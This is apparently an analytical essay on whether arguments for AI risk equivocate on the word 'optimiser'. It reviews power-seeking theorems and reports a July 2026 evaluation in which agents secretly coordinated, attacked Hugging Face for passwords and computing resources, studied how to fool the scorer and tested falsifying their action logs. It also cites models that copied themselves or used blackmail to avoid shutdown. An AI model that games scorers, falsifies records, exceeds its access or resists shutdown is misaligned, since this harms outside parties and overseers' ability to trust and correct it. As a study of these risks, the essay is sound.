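The block-stacking models often did too little, but some newer agents have gone much further than anyone wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber-security evaluation in which each agent had to break into a test program through one particular flaw. In perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the designers had made this impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This evaluation resembles ordinary use more closely than a question about kayaks does, because the agents had long tasks and real tools, and they affected a real company.

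Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what the agents were trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the findings with the same title, reports that this was also the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning. Other agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain passwords and computing resources that the group could use.

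Optimising for the score seems to explain the agents' behaviour better than wanting to do the task as set or wanting only the answers. If the agents had wanted to do the task as set, those with impossible tasks should have reported the problem or kept looking for an honest solution. Some did look for one, but by the third day most of the messages were about deceiving the scorer. If they had wanted only the answers, they should have stopped within hours, because by then they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They carried on because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. They also warned newcomers not to look at the answers, in case the scorer disqualified any agent whose record contained one. That warning makes sense if the agents wanted to pass, but it is hard to see why they would give it if they wanted only the answers.

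The agents did what would have helped their score if the scorer had checked how they found their answers, as they expected. It did not check this, and METR believes that the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so they did not do what would have got them the best score. Any behaviour can be explained by someone who is free to attribute any belief to an agent, as with the man who walks into the rain without an umbrella. Here there is separate evidence for the belief, because the agents had read a paper about the evaluation and discussed this check in their reasoning.

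The claim that each agent was maximising its own score has less support. Some agents took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. Agents with impossible tasks had little to lose, and those recruiting volunteers looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or had already seen the answer. This partly explains why agents volunteered, but it doesn't give them a reason to help. The agents' reasoning shows a general inclination to help their peers, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to work together in some situations.

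There is only limited evidence for another explanation, that the agents were trying to deceive people. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied contain small tests of this. But in the cases METR examined, the agents said they were doing it to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which would have revealed what they were doing to anyone who read it.

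It is harder to rule out that training gave the agents a habit of finding out how their work would be marked, rather than a goal of getting high marks. Either would lead them to study the scorer. The agents' behaviour might differ between the two cases in a task without a score, or in one where they already know exactly how the scorer works. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

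It is also hard to generalise from this case. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and it chose which records to give the investigators by searching for signs of the attack or of the message board that the agents used. The records therefore give little evidence of how common such behaviour was among the other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The records were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and they warn that its analysis was often unreliable.

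### What a trivial utility function could fit

In hindsight, we can fit a trivial utility function to everything these systems did, including GPT-4o's two sets of answers about countries and every message the agents sent. So finding an objective that fits these records is not evidence that a system has a goal.

But such a function could not have produced the predictions that Mazeika and colleagues tested, because it does no better than guessing on a new question, as with the twitching robot. Nor could anyone have used it to predict that a model that uses its abilities well when dividing blocks between towers would probably also do so when measuring the blocks. These results support the narrower claims that a model's forced choices follow a fairly stable ranking and that some models use their abilities more consistently than others.

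The investigators arrived at their explanation of the July attack after reading the records, so they did not predict the attack. But the explanation is much more specific than a trivial utility function, and a future test could prove it wrong. It implies that if OpenAI gave similar agents an impossible task and convinced them that the scorer checked only the answer, they would submit the answer as soon as they had it and stop studying the scorer. If they kept studying it anyway, it would be wrong to say that they were doing so for the score.

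## Which sense of "optimiser" do the arguments for AI risk need?

Many arguments that advanced AI could be a catastrophe for humanity go roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI systems will be optimisers.
2. Optimisers pursue whatever helps them reach their objectives, including resources and their own continued operation.
3. Most objectives that such a system might have conflict with human interests when the system pursues them in this way.
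4. So if people build advanced AI, the outcome is likely to be bad.

Philosophers call the claim about useful means "instrumental convergence", because systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. A machine that makes coffee and a machine that makes paperclips both fail if somebody switches them off. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows how a shared need can turn compatible goals into rival ones. One person wants everything to be red, and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over the supply.

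Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a fuller version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful, "agentic" AI systems and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that systems with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than systems with the right ones, but may still look attractive enough to use. In his argument, some of these systems will seek power over people, humanity will end up with no power, and that will be a catastrophe. Replacing "optimiser" with "agentic" doesn't remove the difficulty, because we still have to ask what kind of agent seeks power.

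### The charge of equivocation

An argument for AI risk equivocates if it uses "optimiser" in one sense to establish that advanced AI will be an optimiser and in another to conclude that it will seek resources. If an optimiser is any system whose behaviour gets the top score from some function, then advanced AI will certainly be one. But so is a robot that switches itself off as soon as it starts, so optimisers in this sense don't generally seek resources. If an optimiser is instead a system that considers every action open to it and takes the one that best serves a lasting objective in the world, it is plausible that it would seek resources, but we need evidence that advanced AI will be like that.

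Grace makes this charge about the word "goal-directed". People expect AI to be goal-directed because companies will pay for it, because training may produce it by accident, and because of coherence arguments. She doubts that these reasons all favour the kind of goal-directedness that would make an AI want to control everything. An AI that maximised a utility function would want this for many utility functions, but no physical system can do the computation needed to maximise one fully. She therefore calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser a "pseudo-agent".

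The range of pseudo-agents starts with a thermostat, followed closely by one that also opens the windows. Much further along, it includes a system that would rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks that humans may not be very far along this range and are already alarming enough.

She is more interested in systems that are less like maximisers than humans are. A household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for a strange new way to tidy or try to make its own behaviour more consistent. Similarly, an AI might help to make a supermarket chain profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would. It would not invent a technology for manipulating people's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour it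 has learned.

Grace also doubts that companies will want the most goal-directed systems they can get. Buyers benefit from a system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective. But if such systems cause serious damage whenever someone slightly misstates the objective, buyers have a reason to choose less goal-directed ones. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

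When Grace wrote this in 2022, she could imagine a future in which most customers wanted systems that turn one kind of input into one kind of output, like an image generator. Maier, Maier and David (2025) report in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that leading AI companies are pursuing more agentic systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also found routes to a high score that their designers had not foreseen, which the household robot would not do. These developments make it less likely that the most capable systems will resemble the robot, but they don't answer the charge of equivocation. Anyone who argues from goal-directedness to danger still has to show that AI will have enough of the dangerous kind of goal-directedness.

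Pressure towards coherence may not supply it either. Grace imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with its view of oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so the correction leaves it just as incoherent. She suspects most corrections would do better, but she doesn't know.

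### Names that suggest too much

Turner has warned AI safety researchers about suggestive names, which can make an equivocation hard to notice. A LessWrong user commenting on his essay gives the example of "optimization pressure", which people confuse with the updates that a training procedure makes to a network's numbers. "Pressure" suggests a force driving the system towards some end, whereas an update is a small change that improves a score on some examples. The user writes under the name mesaoptimizer, the usual term for a learned optimiser, but no longer endorses that concept as a way of thinking about the problem. The user does defend vague terms, which can carry valuable information so long as nobody equivocates with them.

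An older complaint, from a LessWrong reader, is that calling advanced AI a "really powerful optimization process" assumes the conclusion. The reader compared this to proposing the name "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" for the Moon during an argument about whether it is made of Gouda. Others gave the usual reply that the phrase avoids the connotations of "intelligence". They argued that it assumes less than "intelligence" does, because every intelligence is an optimiser but some optimisers may not be intelligent.

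Another participant thought that the new name had misleading connotations of its own. He described a program that optimises an aircraft wing inside a fluid simulator, which it runs an enormous number of times. To optimise a real wing in the same way, the program would need a model of the real world and some way to connect that model with actual wings. People who call both tasks "optimisation" may overlook how much must be added to the program before it can do the second.

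The reply about connotations is a good defence of the name, because a person can call something an optimisation process without claiming that it is dangerous, but it does not justify inferring danger from the name. The wing program is an optimiser by most definitions, yet it has no objective about anything outside the simulator, so we have no reason to expect it to protect its power supply.

### Five senses compared

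The argument works only if "optimiser" means something that advanced AI is likely to be and that gives us reason to expect dangerous behaviour. The table compares five senses of the word. Two of its columns concern behaviour that would make an AI hard to control, namely resisting people who interfere with it and finding new means to its ends.

| What "optimiser" means | Is it true of current systems? | Does it support resistance to interference? | Does it support seeking new means? |
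|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial sense: some function gives its behaviour the top score | Yes, all of them | No | No |
| Trained by optimisation | Yes, nearly all neural networks | No | No |
| Flint's sense: tends to a small target from a wide basin | Of some | Only to disturbances inside the basin | Only if the basin includes cases where the usual means fail |
| Goal-predictive: a goal predicts it better than a list of responses | Of some, in some settings | Only if the goal still predicts well during interference | Only if the goal still predicts well in new situations |
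| Internal search by an objective | Of some game-playing networks, on a loose reading | Only if the search covers the interference and ways to prevent it | Yes, among the options it can search |

If a system lets an engineer switch it off, its trivial utility function gives the top score to being switched off, and if the system never tries anything new, the function gives the top score to never trying anything new.

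Nearly every current neural network is trained by optimisation, but training can reward obedience as easily as resistance. A company could reward a system for stopping whenever someone tells it to, or for using only the tools on a list. We also can't assume that the system will do exactly what training rewarded. Maier and colleagues call this the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and give three reasons why it fails in practice: the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best settings. So a system trained to accept being switched off may sometimes resist. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the errors will tend towards resistance.

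Some current systems are optimisers in Flint's sense. A coding agent that can recover from deleted files is an optimiser at least for that kind of disturbance, though switching it off may put it outside its basin of attraction. We have no reason to expect a ball that always rolls to the bottom of its valley to get there by new means, but we do have reason to expect new means from a robot that lifts the ball over a barrier, because the robot's basin includes cases where rolling doesn't work.

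We can also predict the behaviour of some current systems well by assuming they have a goal, as the tests of language models' forced choices suggest. But those tests did not cover what the models do when somebody tries to switch them off. Like the grid robot with stored answers, a system may fit its goal perfectly only until something blocks its way.

Researchers have found something like internal search in networks that play Sokoban, but not yet in language models. A system that searches can find methods that nobody taught it, provided they are among its options. But search alone is not enough to make a system resist being shut down. A chess program examines millions of positions and finds moves that no human has thought of, yet it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, because neither the plug nor the person is among the things it can search.

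Even the sense that refers to internal search is therefore too weak for the argument. The argument requires a system that can recognise interference as an obstacle, has some way to stop it, and pursues an objective about the world strongly enough to outweigh any reason not to do so. A system could meet these conditions with or without an internal search.

### Counting objectives

Several researchers have tried to prove that most objectives would lead an AI to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021, and a small example shows the idea behind it. A robot must choose between two doors. The left door leads to three rooms, and the robot can pick any one of them and stay there permanently. The right door leads to a single room, where the robot is permanently switched off.

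Suppose we draw a reward for each of the four rooms independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Three of the rooms are behind the left door, so a robot that always goes to the room with the highest reward will avoid being switched off under three quarters of the reward functions drawn this way.

Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and count the ways of rearranging them among the states, so they don't need to assume that the rewards are independent. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and the 4 is behind the left door in 18 of them. In general, they compare two choices that lead to separate sets of future states. If the first choice makes available a relabelled copy of everything the second does, at least as many arrangements favour the first as favour the second, however much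 the agent discounts the future.

They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the three rooms on the left is worth 0.75 on average, while the room on the right is worth 0.5. The left side therefore gives the robot more power.

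The example assumes that the robot chooses the best option by its own reward function, that rewards belong to states, and that neither door costs anything. It also treats all arrangements of the rewards alike, as if nobody had designed or trained the robot. So a theorem of this kind describes what an optimiser in a strong sense would do with most of the objectives it might have, but it can't show that an AI will be an optimiser.

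### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue it. The argument needs the third, much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

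The theorem mainly concerns keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which give enough weight to the distant future will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that "power", as they define it, is just being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek it to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also thinks the result about shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument, because an AI's resistance to being switched off helps explain how it might succeed in disempowering humanity, but not why it would try.

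Thorstad's best-developed objection is about the counting. Suppose we replace the room where the robot is switched off with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of states in which the robot only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If nine of the twelve rooms are in Dreamland, the best room is there in three quarters of draws. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now lead the robot to go and count sheep for ever.

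A defender of the theorem can accept this result, but then designers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting rooms are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but it means that we can infer little about what an agent will prefer from the number of states. This would also apply to the original count, in which being switched off was only one of four states.

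Thorstad also questions what rearranged rewards have to do with behaviour, since an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those four values to the four actions, 18 favour a crime. But this doesn't mean he had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and Thorstad thinks training could do the same for an AI.

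The critique depends on this comparison between training and upbringing, which is open to dispute. Thorstad supports the comparison by pointing out that the familiar examples of badly learned goals come from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand what people want far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons.

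Like other answers to hypothetical questions, this is weak evidence about behaviour. The models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong. But the attack was far less serious than an attempt to take power from humanity, so it does not show the degree of power-seeking that Thorstad asks for.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that can move resources between them. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can gain something elsewhere by doing so, and it will strip even a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this unsurprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about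 and grinds up every morning. If the designers make the agent care a great deal about the region where humans live, the same result implies that it will move resources into that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a partial answer. In their simplest example, an agent that cares about the region where humans live rearranges it to suit its own values. This could be very bad for those people if the agent values the wrong things about them. Whether it would be depends on what designers can teach an AI to value, which the model leaves open.

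### Papers that say what they assume

Some recent papers state explicitly what kind of agent they assume. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and says that he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and excludes no region of possible utility functions. He gives probability zero to constant functions, which value all outcomes equally and so make every policy optimal, because a system with such a function has in effect no goals.

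Tarsney's simplest definition of power compares the options themselves, rather than relabelled copies of them. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything from it that it could from the other, and more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival is an example, with some idealisation, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Dreamland isn't a counterexample, because an agent there can't do what it could have done elsewhere, and neither position is more powerful by this definition.

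The drawback is that the definition doesn't cover most real choices, which open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably do. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each.

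An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the position that lets it rule one out, because it is then certain to be content. In the position that lets it raise a probability, its chance of being content is only five in six. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest prefers to raise a probability, because this gives it a chance of one half, instead of one third, of getting the outcome it wants. To predict which position an agent will choose, we need to know something about how its goals arose.

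Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Such an agent has a reason to take that chance under nearly any objective, unless its prospects are already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal to try. The prediction is much weaker for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power carries great risks. Tarsney also allows that an AI might dislike power-seeking in itself.

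*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. The paper tries to avoid relying on random goals. It derives the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence, so it needs no assumption about how likely different goals are. But it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives us "an incentive, not a prediction".

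The robot with two doors shows how much the magnitude matters. Suppose again that each reward may be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that using the left door reduces the robot's reward by a fixed amount. If the reduction is 0.25, the left door is better in only about half of the draws. If it is 0.5, the left door is better in about 27 per cent. Avoiding being switched off is still useful for most objectives, but for many of them it is no longer worth the lost reward.

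Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't specify exactly what they want and can't make a trained system follow a specification exactly. The more strongly training then optimises an imperfect score, the greater the risk that a high score won't reflect what the developers want. This part of the argument requires only that training optimises something. They conclude that people would lose control if agentic AI also pursues resources and its own continued operation. Readers who reject that condition can still accept that trained systems will sometimes do the wrong thing.

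Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say that resources and continued operation may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and its constraints, but they deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. They also describe dangers that don't depend on the AI being an optimiser in any strong sense, such as people misusing a system that works as its makers intended, or competing companies releasing systems before they are safe.

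### The defence from capability

The best answer to the charge of equivocation is to drop the word "optimiser" and argue from what AI systems can do. Suppose that a system reliably succeeds at hard tasks of kinds that nobody has given it before. It can't be relying only on a list of responses to familiar situations. To succeed reliably, it has to find another method when the usual one fails. Such a system steers towards results in a stronger sense than a stone or a thermostat does, whatever goes on inside it. Companies want to build systems like this because they would be useful, so the premise doesn't rely on a trivial definition.

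*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* develops this idea in a story about a language model that seems to have none of the dangerous features. It has no wants and no memory, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts it for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

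The program is a simple agent, although the model had no goal of creating one. The model was trained to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. The user decides not to run the program. If run, it might crash or order far too many paperclips. In the essay's worst case, copies of the program call the model repeatedly, improve one another's code and become something nobody can control.

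Banning agents doesn't solve the problem in the story. When the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. When the user asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the model helps invent machines that copy themselves and could kill everybody. The danger, according to the essay, is that being extremely good at general tasks "makes dangerous things accessible", and an agent is one of the most effective tools within reach.

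The story avoids the equivocation because it does not assume that the model has a goal of its own. Its weak point is the assumption that the model's answers would be so good. The essay calls it a "pure coincidence" that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer, and acknowledges that nothing in training selected for answers so much better than those the model was trained on. A model that had learned to write what a helpful expert would write might well just suggest buying the paperclips online. The story therefore supports the claim that if a system's answers are good enough, some of them will be dangerous to carry out, even if the system has no goals.

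Capability also doesn't determine which tasks a system will adopt. A system could be just as good at "get the paperclips without breaking the law, and stop if anyone tells you to", a task it would fail by resisting the user. A defender can reply that people rarely state all the limits they care about, and that a very capable system will find methods nobody thought to forbid. Thorstad would answer that a system which understands people well can supply the missing limits itself. But evidence that a system understands a limit doesn't establish that it will keep to it.

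The Hugging Face attack gives the defender some support here, because people could see that the agents were seeking new means, such as passwords and computing resources, without establishing whether they searched internally. Maier and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. This evidence bears directly on the claim that advanced AI will pursue useful means. Researchers can extend it by blocking the permitted way to finish a task, leaving a forbidden one open, and telling the system to stop halfway through. The argument gains support under any definition of "optimiser" if more capable systems take the forbidden way more often or carry on after the order to stop, and it loses support if they become more likely to report the problem and stop.
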